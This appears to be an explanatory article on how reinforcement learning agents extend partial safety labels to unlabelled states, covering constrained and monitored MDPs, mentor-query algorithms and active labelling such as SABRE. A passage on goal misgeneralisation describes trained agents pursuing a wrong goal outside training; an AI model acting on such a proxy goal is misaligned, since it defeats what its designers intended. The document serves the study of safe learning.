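# Extending safety labels from some states to the rest in reinforcement learning

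## What partial safety labels are and why they must be extended

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use the method for robots, game-playing programs and language models. They usually also want the agent to avoid certain actions, and one way to achieve this is to supply judgements, such as that a particular action is unsafe in a particular situation. Such judgements almost never cover everything. Partial safety labels are judgements of "safe" or "unsafe" that cover only some of the states, actions or trajectories an agent can meet, and the agent still has to act in the cases they leave out.

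### States, rewards and costs

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (a state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next), a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with each one shrunk by γ for every step of delay:

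G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The return discounts a reward by a factor γ for each step before it arrives. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The return at one step equals that step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, so an algorithm can estimate the value of one state from its estimate for the next. A good or bad event therefore changes the values of the states that led up to it.

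In a small problem, V can be a table with one entry per state, but few interesting problems are that small. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) studies a toy robot that waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid, for which a table would need more than 10¹⁸ entries. The alternative is function approximation, in which a neural network computes the value or the policy from a description of the state. The network uses the same parameters for every state, so learning about one state changes the output for others.

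The standard formulation keeps safety separate from the reward, although safety can also be included in the reward as a penalty. In a constrained Markov decision process, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, every action has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward. The agent must maximise expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. A common method is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and raise λ while the expected total cost exceeds d.

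A limit on average cost allows occasional unsafe steps. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) sets a budget of 25 units of cost per episode on ten simulated control tasks, and an agent that occasionally clips a hazard can stay within it. An instantaneous constraint is stricter because the cost must stay under the limit at every step. A prohibition, which is a judgement that the agent must not take a given action in a given state, is an instantaneous constraint.

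### Labels with gaps in them

These formulas all assume that c(s, a) has a known value for every state and action. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) define a complete labelling function U(s, a), which equals 1 if action a in state s has any chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next step, and 0 otherwise. They test their method on grid worlds such as Frozen Lake, where the hazards are holes in the ice and a programmer can easily list them.

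With partial labels, U still exists but nobody has it in full. The agent's training instead contains a function L(s, a) with three possible values: safe, unsafe and unlabelled. When the value is safe or unsafe, it matches U, assuming the labeller makes no mistakes (this assumption becomes a problem later). An unlabelled value carries no information about U. A state is unlabelled when all its actions are unlabelled. Extending the labels means settling on a function Û that agrees with L on every labelled state-action pair and also classifies all the others as safe or unsafe. Û may be written down or only implicit in the agent's behaviour.

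Labels can also be coarser than one per action. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, use stop-feedback, in which a supervisor halts the run at the first unsafe step and only that step gets a cost label. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, study what can be done with 200 yes-or-no labels for whether a whole run went over its safety budget, plus comparisons of which of two short clips looks safer. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), the only labels are positive. The states an expert visited count as safe, and the rest are an unlabeled mix of safe and unsafe states.

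Some states go unlabeled partly because people are slow to label them. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes feedback on single states as expensive to collect from human evaluators. Sensors have a similar limit. The owner of the plant-watering robot could put a moisture probe in every pot, but as Mohammedalamen and Bowling point out, that may cost more than it is worth, and the robot must keep watering sensibly while the owner is out.

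Some states lack safety labels because collecting them can be dangerous. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) observes that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its world will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the consequences. This is a bad way to gather data with an expensive machine. Some states do permanent damage, and *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for needing samples from exactly those states. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) avoids some of this trial and error by having the agent learn almost entirely inside a safe set of states, but the method starts from a policy that already stays in that set.

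Labels from a human judge can also be incomplete. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses the example of a cleaning robot that should not roll down the stairs. Someone can look at the robot's camera image from the top step and label "roll forward" as unsafe without the robot having to do it. But in the paper's setting, the robot can ask only about states it has already observed, since nobody knows in advance what its camera will show. A robot that has never been near the stairs therefore can't ask about them. As a result, an agent that trains more carefully may have fewer labels for the states where they matter most.

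### Why a blank cannot stay blank

States without safety labels can't be ignored, because a policy has to produce an action in every state. Training must either assign a value where a label is missing or leave that term out of the calculation, and either choice affects the learned policy.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling measured this for missing rewards. In their experiment, the watering robot sees its reward only on steps when it asks for monitoring, and each request carries a penalty of 0.2. The best behaviour is to ask until it has learned the task and then stop. They compared three ways of handling the missing rewards. An agent that counted them as zero kept asking at every step. An agent that discarded the unmonitored steps kept asking whenever it watered a plant. An agent that trained a model to predict the missing rewards from the ones it had seen soon stopped asking and watered well.

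That result is about reward. The same shortcut looks worse for safety, because a cost of zero means that an action is safe. Filling the gaps in a cost function with zeros therefore marks every unlabelled action as safe.

### How a prohibition reaches an unlabelled state

A judgement made in one state can come to apply in another through three mechanisms, and all three may affect a single agent at once.

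A *constraint model* predicts the missing label. It is a learned function that takes any state and action and outputs whether the action is prohibited. Saunders and colleagues built an early one for Atari games. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked catastrophic moves, and then a classifier trained on those decisions took over. The model blocks an action in an unlabelled state if that state resembles ones in which people blocked the same action.

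A *value function* extends labels according to what states lead to, so a labelled state and an unlabelled one need not look alike. If a labeller has marked only the moment of failure, a value function trained on cost instead of reward assigns high predicted cost to the states that tend to lead there. In the version that Simsir and colleagues use, a state's value is the average of γ^τ over possible futures, where τ is the number of steps until the agent's first violation. A future with no violation counts as zero. At γ = 0.9, a state three steps before an inevitable violation gets 0.73 and a state ten steps before gets 0.35, though nobody labelled either.

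This matters even for someone who holds a complete set of one-step labels. The function U of Anisimov and colleagues looks only one step ahead, so an action that leads into a trap, a state that is still harmless but has no safe exit, receives U = 0. Saunders and colleagues noticed the same thing in Pong, where just before the agent loses a point it is often too late to do anything and the decisive mistake lies hundreds of frames back. (They chose catastrophes for their experiments that the agent could still avoid at the last moment.)

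*Shared parameters* spread a prohibition unintentionally. When training lowers an action's probability in the states the agent visits, it also lowers it in states the agent has not reached, because the policy uses the same weights for both. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even in states where the action is valid. There is no separate predictor to inspect, because the prohibition exists only as a low probability in the policy itself.

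### A floor with 200 cells

In a hypothetical example, a robot moves around a floor of 200 cells, each either safe or unsafe for it to drive onto. Someone has labelled 50 of the cells, 10 as unsafe and 40 as safe. The 10 cells labelled unsafe are all wet and have warning signs, while the 40 labelled safe are dry and have no signs.

The other 150 cells have no label. Of these, 20 are wet with a sign, 10 are wet without one, 5 are dry but have a sign that somebody forgot to remove, and 115 are dry with no sign. Only wet cells are dangerous, so 30 of the unlabelled cells are hazards and 120 are safe.

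The rules "avoid wet cells" and "avoid signs" both fit all 50 labels. They agree on every labeled cell, so a learner that sees only the labels has no grounds for choosing between them. Bennett and colleagues use the term "region of disagreement" for the states where rules that fit all the labels give different answers. For these two rules, the region consists of 15 cells, the 10 wet ones without a sign and the 5 dry ones with a sign. Other rules also fit the labels, including the two at the bottom of this table.

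| Rule for the unlabelled cells | Hazards it allows (of 30) | Safe cells it forbids (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid wet cells | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid signs | 10 | 5 |
| Avoid cells that are wet or have a sign | 0 | 5 |
| Avoid only cells that are wet and have a sign | 10 | 0 |
| Allow every unlabelled cell | 30 | 0 |
| Forbid every unlabelled cell | 0 | 120 |

The middle column counts missed hazards, which are unsafe actions in unlabelled states that the agent or its constraint model treats as allowed (U = 1 and Û = 0). The right-hand column counts needless prohibitions, which are safe actions in unlabelled states that the agent or its model treats as forbidden (U = 0 and Û = 1). The two are counted separately because a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between them. "Avoid signs" is correct for 135 of the 150 unlabelled cells, or 90%, but lets the robot onto a third of the hazards.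 Allowing everything is correct for 80% of the cells.

"Avoid wet or signed" is a sensible compromise on this floor, because it forbids only five harmless cells and misses no hazards. It works this well only because there are two candidate features and five stray signs. If the labelled hazards also shared a floor colour, a corner of the building and a time of day, avoiding everything that resembled them in any respect could forbid most of the floor.

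Trained agents do learn the wrong member of such a pair. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in a maze. In training the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns nearly the same reward as "go to the cheese", and some agents trained in the standard way still head for the corner after the cheese has moved. The paper also proves a condition under which this can happen. A training situation is distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there earns less reward than pursuing the right one. Suppose training can stop at any policy that scores within ε of the best achievable, with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If distinguishing situations make up no more than a fraction ε of training, then training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal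 everywhere. The labelled part of the floor meets this condition because it contains no distinguishing situations.

The theorem shows that the wrong policy is available, but not which policy training will find. According to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still do not understand goal generalisation well enough to predict which goal an agent will pursue outside its training situations.

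The two errors are seldom equally harmful, and designers often accept many needless prohibitions to avoid one missed hazard. Saunders and colleagues did this by blocking every action that their classifier scored above a threshold. They suggest starting with the threshold so low that the classifier blocks far too much, then raising it until the agent can learn the game. The method works as long as the scores rank dangerous actions above harmless ones. It fails with a model that has learned "avoid signs", because such a model gives the 10 wet cells without a sign the same score as the 115 dry cells without one. A threshold low enough to catch the 10 would forbid the entire floor.

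## When labelled states can settle the unlabelled ones

Labels on some states carry no information about the rest without a further assumption. If k state-action pairs are unlabelled and each is either safe or unsafe, there are 2ᵏ ways to label them, all consistent with the existing labels. On the floor of 200 cells, the 150 unlabelled ones allow 2¹⁵⁰ complete maps, about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵, and exactly half of those maps mark any given unlabelled cell as safe. Labelling 149 of the 150 still leaves two maps, one with the last cell safe and one with it unsafe.

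Suppose the safety of a cell depends only on whether it is wet and whether it has a sign. This assumption rules out most of the maps, because there are then only four kinds of cell and 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The existing labels settle two of the kinds, which leaves the first four rules in the table above. Those rules disagree only on the other two kinds, so labelling one cell of each would identify the correct rule and settle all 150 cells. If the assumption is false, say because some of the dry cells have loose tiles, the same two labels produce a wrong map without any indication that it is wrong.

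Every method for extending labels relies on an assumption like this, often implicitly. Two lines of research state their assumptions precisely enough to prove what follows from them.

### Rewards the agent cannot always see

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. The robot's world is an ordinary Markov decision process that produces a reward at every step. A second process, the monitor, determines whether the robot sees that reward. The monitor has its own states (owner at home, sensor switched on) and may also have actions and costs, such as the watering robot's paid requests for monitoring. When the reward is hidden, the robot receives the symbol ⊥, which is different from a reward of zero. It still aims to maximise the sum of all rewards, including those it never sees.

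In this model, the monitor does not affect the reward itself. Spilling water is equally bad whether or not the owner is watching, so a robot with this assumption built in can learn from one spill the owner sees and apply the lesson when the owner is out. This extends labels only modestly, because the judgement carries over only when the robot's surroundings and action are the same.

Whether this is enough depends on which reward functions the agent cannot tell apart. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if, whatever the agent does, everything it can observe has the same probability under both. Mohammedalamen and Bowling summarise the resulting classes. A problem is *solvable* if one policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent cannot distinguish from the true one, and *unsolvable* otherwise. The extreme case is a *hopeless* problem, in which every policy is optimal for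 some indistinguishable reward function, as happens when the agent never sees any reward.

For worlds with finitely many states and actions, Parisi and colleagues proved that an agent can learn an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to reach any situation from any other, each reward must be visible under some condition of the monitor, and the visible rewards must be the true ones. The proof uses an agent that keeps a table of the average reward it has seen for each state and action. With unlimited exploration, it keeps updating every entry, so the averages converge to the true values. Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state) then works on the table as if no reward had been hidden.

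An agent that explores badly can fail even on a solvable problem. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which reduces its reward. Many exploration methods are optimistic: they rate an untested option highly until experience corrects the rating. An optimistic agent in this corridor takes the near coin every time and never presses the button, so no observation corrects its estimate of the coin's value.

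Partial safety labels usually create an unsolvable problem. If a useful shortcut on the floor crosses an unlabelled cell, the shortcut is the best route under one map and a disaster under another, so no policy is best under both. The problem is still not hopeless, because driving onto the ten known hazards is bad under every map. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a worst-case objective for such cases. In its example, the agent has three moves. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and the third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The worst-case policy takes the gold because the third move might lead to a snake.

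Pessimism about hidden rewards also discourages an agent from going to look at rewards that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate the pessimistic learner with a second one that only tries to observe hidden rewards. They prove that the combination comes close to the worst-case optimum after a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. On the floor, though, an agent following that optimum would avoid every unlabelled cell, including the safe ones.

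The classification treats states as separate rows in a table and ignores any resemblance between them. A room where the robot sees rewards only in the left half is therefore formally unsolvable. Yet Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering robot did nearly as well in the right half, where the plants look the same. It could rely on the extra assumption that similar states deserve similar judgements.

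### Local generalisation

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turn that assumption into an inequality. They suppose that the agent can consult a mentor, who knows what to do in each state. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in s. A catastrophe here is any harm that nobody can repair. States are points in a space with n dimensions, so any two have a distance ‖s − s′‖. Local generalisation holds if there is a constant L such that, for all states s and s′,

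|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Both terms on the left measure safety in state s, the first for the mentor's action for s and the second for an action borrowed from s′. Borrowing from a state at distance 0.1 can therefore reduce safety by at most 0.1L.

A more familiar condition, Lipschitz continuity, implies local generalisation when the mentor always picks the safest action. It requires the safety of each action to change by at most L per unit of distance between states. The mentor's action for s′ may then be less safe in s than in s′, by up to L per unit. The mentor's action for s may also be safer in s than in s′, again by up to L per unit. Local generalisation therefore holds with constant 2L.

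### How many labels a room needs

The inequality makes it possible to count the labels needed. Suppose a robot is in a square room with 10 m sides, the mentor's actions carry no risk, L = 0.5 per metre, and a risk of 0.1 is tolerable. If the mentor has shown a safe action at some point, the robot can reuse it up to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 m away, so each safe label covers a disc of that radius.

The largest square that fits inside such a disc has sides of 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28 m. Covering the room with those squares takes 36 rows of 36, or 1,296 labels. A more efficient arrangement than a grid would need fewer labels, but never fewer than 796, the area of the room divided by the area of one disc. Halving the tolerable risk to 0.05 halves the radius and raises the number of labels in the grid to 5,041.

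A robot's state usually includes more than its position. Speed, heading and load each add a dimension, and each dimension increases the count steeply. The table covers the case where each added coordinate also has a range of 10 and affects risk on the same scale.

| Dimensions of the state | Labels along each side | Safe labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 36 | 1,296 |
| 3 | 44 | 85,184 |
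| 4 | 50 | 6,250,000 |
| 5 | 56 | about 551 million |

A tolerance of 0.1 is also far too high if it applies at every step. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of ten steps has only a 35% chance of staying safe throughout. The radius must therefore be smaller when the agent has to operate for longer.

### An agent that asks when a state is unfamiliar

Somebody has to supply the safe labels, and the agent cannot safely find them by trial. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing tells the agent in advance which is which. Their agent asks the mentor instead. At each step it does the following:

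1. A default learner proposes an action. This learner holds a set of candidate policies and gives each a weight. On randomly chosen steps it consults the mentor and cuts the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. The agent looks through the states it has stored from earlier requests for help and finds the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and stores the new state with it.
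4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The second step compares the current state only with states where the mentor took the same action, because a similar state in which the mentor braked is no reason to accelerate.

Suppose the agent takes an action that the mentor would not have taken in that state. The mentor did take it in some state within ε of that one, so local generalisation caps the added risk at Lε. The guarantee follows because the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of such mistakes, and the default learner keeps that number small. The number of requests for help in unfamiliar states grows at most like (1/ε)ⁿ, by the same kind of covering argument as in the room example.

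Let T be the number of decisions the agent will make. Plaut and colleagues set ε to 1/T^(1/(n+1)), so the test of familiarity is stricter for longer tasks. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total added risk and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks are then both at most 1/T^(1/(2n+2)), so both tend to zero as T grows.

This result concerns total error, whereas ordinary learning theorems show only that the *average* error per step tends to zero, which would allow a thousand crashes in a million decisions. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor will be about as reckless. It also compares long tasks with short ones. An agent with a longer task is more cautious from its first step, and its accumulated risk does not shrink during the task.

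The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an environment with irreversible mistakes. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows a separate path, so an agent that falls into a trap on the first step loses reward on every later step. The extension requires local generalisation to hold for the transition probabilities. Borrowing an action from a state at distance ε then changes the next-state probabilities by at most Lε, and the agent's path stays statistically close to the mentor's. The reward lost per step tends to zero.

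The rates are slow. For a million decisions, the formula 1/T^(1/(2n+2)) gives 3% when the state has one dimension, 10% when it has two and 53% when it has ten. Reaching 10% in ten dimensions would take 10²² decisions. These figures leave out the constants, so they show the trend but cannot be used to predict how a real system would perform. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that their agent starts with no data and learns only by asking, and that an initial data set could greatly reduce the number of questions. Partial safety labels are such a data set, but the theorem does not cover an agent that starts with them.

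### How simple the mentor's policy must be

The default learner makes few mistakes only if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The theorem holds under either of two measures of simplicity, which are easiest to explain when there are only two actions.

The *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension* of a class of policies is the largest number of states on which the policies can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, threshold rules on a line from 0 to 1 forbid an action above some point and allow it below. They can give either answer on a single state, but they can never forbid the action at the lower of two states and allow it at the higher one, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that use one interval have a VC dimension of 2.

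The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner when the adversary picks each new state after seeing the learner's earlier answers. It is infinite for thresholds, because the adversary can present the midpoint of the interval where the threshold might still lie, declare the learner's answer wrong, and repeat this forever with the remaining half.

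A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for the guarantee, even if an adversary chooses the states. A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are *smooth*, meaning the adversary chooses only a probability distribution for the next state and cannot concentrate it too much. For example, if the smoothness parameter σ is 0.1, a region covering 1% of the space can receive at most 10% of the probability. The midpoint trick then stops working, because the adversary would have to place states in an ever narrower stretch.

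Thresholds are manageable even without smoothness. Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for one-dimensional states that divides the line into short stretches, queries once in each, and splits any stretch that it uses often. With L = 1 and a million decisions, one setting of the algorithm makes at most about 158,000 queries and adds at most 0.004 to the probability of catastrophe. The algorithm works because of local generalisation. The adversary can still force mistakes near the threshold, but mistakes that close to a correctly labelled state barely raise the probability of catastrophe.

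### What goes wrong without the assumptions

Plaut and colleagues also prove that some assumption like local generalisation is necessary. Without it, for any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, there are worlds in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's probability of catastrophe tends to 1 as T grows. This is true even if the mentor's policy is a single interval and the states arrive uniformly at random, which are easy conditions for ordinary learning.

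Suppose, to illustrate the proof, that a line is divided into 10,000 equal sections and one is picked at random. The mentor takes action 1 in that section and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. The agent makes a million decisions and asks 100 questions. The chance that any question falls in the special section is at most 1%, but about 100 of the million states will fall there. An agent that chooses 0 whenever it is unsure fails on the first of those states. An agent that tries 1 in a section it has not asked about is almost certainly in one where 1 is fatal. Answers from neighbouring sections don't help, because an action that is safe in one section can be fatal in the next.

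Local generalisation is not enough on its own either. A second theorem in the same paper shows that if local generalisation holds but the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, the agent's probability of catastrophe again tends to 1. In an example with the same 10,000 sections, a coin toss decides which action is safe in each one. The wrong action carries no risk at the edges of a section and a small risk in the middle, just small enough to satisfy the inequality. With L = 1, a wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that has asked about 100 sections must guess in the others, so it is wrong on about half of its million decisions. Each mistake carries little risk, but the agent makes so many that its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 4 in a million.

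### Similar according to which description?

One objection is that distance depends on how the states are described. Plaut and colleagues discuss this with a medical example. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but suppose the risk jumps for anything over 3 mm. If the description records size as one number, the two spots are close together but may need different treatment. No value of L satisfies the inequality, because two spots on either side of the 3 mm threshold can be arbitrarily close in size.

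They reply that a better description would show the two spots to be dissimilar. The proof requires only that some suitable description exists. The agent never has to write it down, only to measure the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant stored state.

This reply is correct, but it establishes less than it seems to, because a suitable description always exists. Any description becomes suitable if we add a coordinate that records the mentor's action, scaled so that states with different actions are far apart. The inequality then holds in every possible world, including the one with the fatal section. But an agent could measure distances in that description only if it already knew the mentor's action in each state, so the main difficulty is obtaining a distance measure the agent can use. Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm needs perfect distances, which they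 compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built such a detector.

A learner can also ignore a difference that its inputs do contain. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that their robot watered cacti like ordinary plants, although the two had different codes in its input.

On the floor of 200 cells, whether labels generalise depends mostly on how the cells are described. If a camera picks up signs but not moisture, wet and dry cells without signs are at distance zero from each other, and local generalisation fails for every L. Describing each cell by two numbers, 1 or 0 for wet and 1 or 0 for signed, avoids this. An agent that asks for a label whenever the nearest labelled cell is more than 0.5 away will then ask at the first wet cell without a sign and at the first dry cell with one, and those two labels settle the remaining cells.

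## Choosing which states to label

On the floor of 200 cells, two well-chosen labels determine the labels of all the others. Picking at random from the 150 unlabelled cells takes about 29 labels on average to find such a pair, because only 15 of them have water without a sign or a sign without water. Labelling the cells that the robot drives onto may never work. If the robot avoids anything wet or signed, it never enters those 15 cells, so the same rules remain possible however many labels it collects.

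Designers mostly choose among three approaches. They can label whichever states the agent visits, states where candidate rules give different labels, or states that a model generates.

### The cost of labelling whatever the agent visits

In their Atari experiments, Saunders and colleagues had a person judge every move the agent proposed. They give a formula for the time this takes:

C = t × ρ × N

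Here t is the number of seconds per label, and N is the number of catastrophes a classifier must be trained on to recognise them reliably. The ratio ρ is the number of observations the person must judge for each catastrophe. An attempt that the person blocks also counts as a catastrophe. In their version of Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen.

| Who is playing and who is labelling | t | ρ | N | Total time |
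|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent, ordinary labeller | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Agent that already avoids the danger, ordinary labeller | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | about 110 days |
| Agent that already avoids the danger, labeller at the human speed limit | 0.1 s | 100,000 | 120 | about 14 days |

The first row gives the time for the experiment itself, 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Starting the labelling with such an agent would have taken 9.6 million seconds. The person would see a dangerous move every two minutes with the untrained agent and every 22 hours with the trained one.

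So a safer agent yields fewer useful labels, yet the agents people most want to certify are those that are nearly safe. Faster learning doesn't necessarily help, since an agent that quickly learns to avoid catastrophes also stops producing examples of them. Dangers that are hard to reach produce few examples even at the start of training. Saunders and colleagues estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with deadly ledges in the game Montezuma's Revenge, and that watching it would take a person at least a year.

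The formula assumes that a person judges each observation separately, which is sometimes unnecessary. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, labelled 1,300 recorded robot runs in about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds per run. The labeller marked the frame where the failure began, and all earlier frames counted as safe and all later ones as unsafe. This shortcut works only if failures last until the end of the recording. It also requires somebody to let the robot fail and record it.

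Labelling whole runs can take even less work. Haroon and Fleming cut the number of states they gave their filter per labelled run a hundredfold, to roughly 2,000 states across 200 runs. The share of unsafe runs among those the filter kept rose only from 29% to 35%. They attribute the small increase to their tasks, in which a few simple features of the state separate safe runs from unsafe ones. The saving may be smaller where the hazards are more varied.

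### Labelling only where candidate rules disagree

Any sensible rule would correctly classify most of the 100,000 observations per catastrophe in Pong, so there is little reason to show them to a person. Suppose a robot can safely climb ramps up to some unknown steepness, and a person has labeled a 5° ramp safe and a 25° ramp unsafe. Every threshold between 5° and 25° fits those labels. Asking about a 3° ramp eliminates none of these thresholds, while asking about a 15° ramp eliminates half. Asking about the midpoint of the remaining range five times narrows it from 20° to less than 1°.

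Bennett and colleagues built an algorithm called SABRE on this principle. It needs four things:

- a class of candidate safety rules that contains the true rule and has a finite VC dimension;
- one policy that is known to be always safe, such as staying still or handing control to an expert;
- a labeller who answers correctly, between episodes, about any action in any state the agent has observed;
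- a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward while using only policies from a permitted set.

SABRE then works as follows:

1. It finds all the candidate rules that fit the labels so far. The permitted policies are those that every one of these rules classifies as safe, plus the known safe policy.
2. It sets aside the reward for the real task and gives the agent a reward of 1 for each visit to a state in the region of disagreement, where the remaining rules differ about at least one action. It trains a permitted policy on this reward.
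3. It runs that policy for a batch of episodes and asks for labels on the disputed actions in the states the agent saw. It asks nothing about the other actions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times with the same permitted policies, then uses the new labels to update the permitted set and starts another round.
5. After as many rounds as an episode has steps, it trains on the real reward, still using only permitted policies.

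The number of rounds matches the length of an episode because the agent can only look at states it can reach through actions already known to be safe. Each round extends its knowledge by about one step.

The agent never takes an unsafe action during training, because a permitted policy is safe according to every rule that fits the labels, and the true rule is one of them. Given the assumptions, this holds with certainty, while the final policy's reward is within ε of the best safe policy's with probability at least 1 − δ.

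With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most

A × log(1/ε) × log(1/δ) × H² × d_Π × d_θ² × d_VC

where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. The last three terms measure complexity. The policy-cover dimension d_Π is roughly the number of policies needed to cover everywhere that safe policies can go. The disagreement coefficient d_θ limits how much of the world stays in dispute once the remaining rules are all close to the true one, and d_VC is the VC dimension of the class of rules.

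SABRE's bound on episodes grows much faster than its bound on labels, at least in proportion to H⁴/ε. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the bound on labels but multiplies the H⁴/ε part of the bound on episodes by 100. SABRE thus reduces the labeller's work by having the agent run more episodes. The bound on labels can still be large, because d_Π can be as large as the number of states in an environment with no structure. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for learning rewards, where the number of queries depends on the complexity of the class of reward functions.

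Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small artificial world with four actions, five steps per episode and 21 hidden states. The agent could take a high-reward path, where it would learn little about safety, or a low-reward path, where it would learn about safety quickly. SABRE took the low-reward path first, then switched and earned close to the best possible return. Over 7,000 episodes it took no unsafe actions and asked for labels on about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it met. Bennett and colleagues also discuss a simpler method that pursues the real reward and asks for a label whenever it meets a disputed state. Because this method does not seek out disputed states, it is hard to prove how quickly it would resolve them or how many labels it would request.

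SABRE's weak point is its assumption that the true rule is among the candidates. If loose tiles are dangerous but the candidates concern only water and signs, SABRE stops requesting labels after two, because the remaining candidates agree on every cell. One wrong label can do similar damage, because it permanently eliminates the true rule. A richer class of candidates gives some protection, but the candidates then disagree on more cells. If every possible map of the floor is a candidate, SABRE has no advantage over labelling all the cells.

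### What later work changed

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object to assuming a known safe policy, because even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action one metre from a brick wall at 100 km/h. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, instead assumes that similar states and actions have similar safety features, and that the designer knows a conservative policy under which the state changes only slowly, such as driving at a low constant speed. These assumptions allow it to bound how far the agent might drift from familiar states during the rest of the episode. LoBiSaRL therefore guarantees safety at every step of an episode, but only with high probability. It also receives a safety label for every action it takes, so it lacks SABRE's advantage of needing few labels.

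Both algorithms need someone who knows which states are safe. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) replaces that person with a simulator. Before the agent acts, the method simulates the action and searches for a sequence of actions that leads back to the previous state. If harm is irreversible, finding such a sequence proves that the new state is safe.

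In 300,000 random simulated trajectories among obstacles, the method missed no hazards, but it forbade 264,064 safe actions when it required a close return to the starting state and 27,974 when it allowed a looser one. During training on two small control tasks, the learning algorithm never violated the constraints with the check. Without it, the same algorithm violated them in 77% of episodes on one task and 5% on the other. The check depends on the accuracy of the simulator and on what its description of the state includes. For example, if the state records only the robot's position, a robot that scratches a wall and drives back counts as having returned to its starting state.

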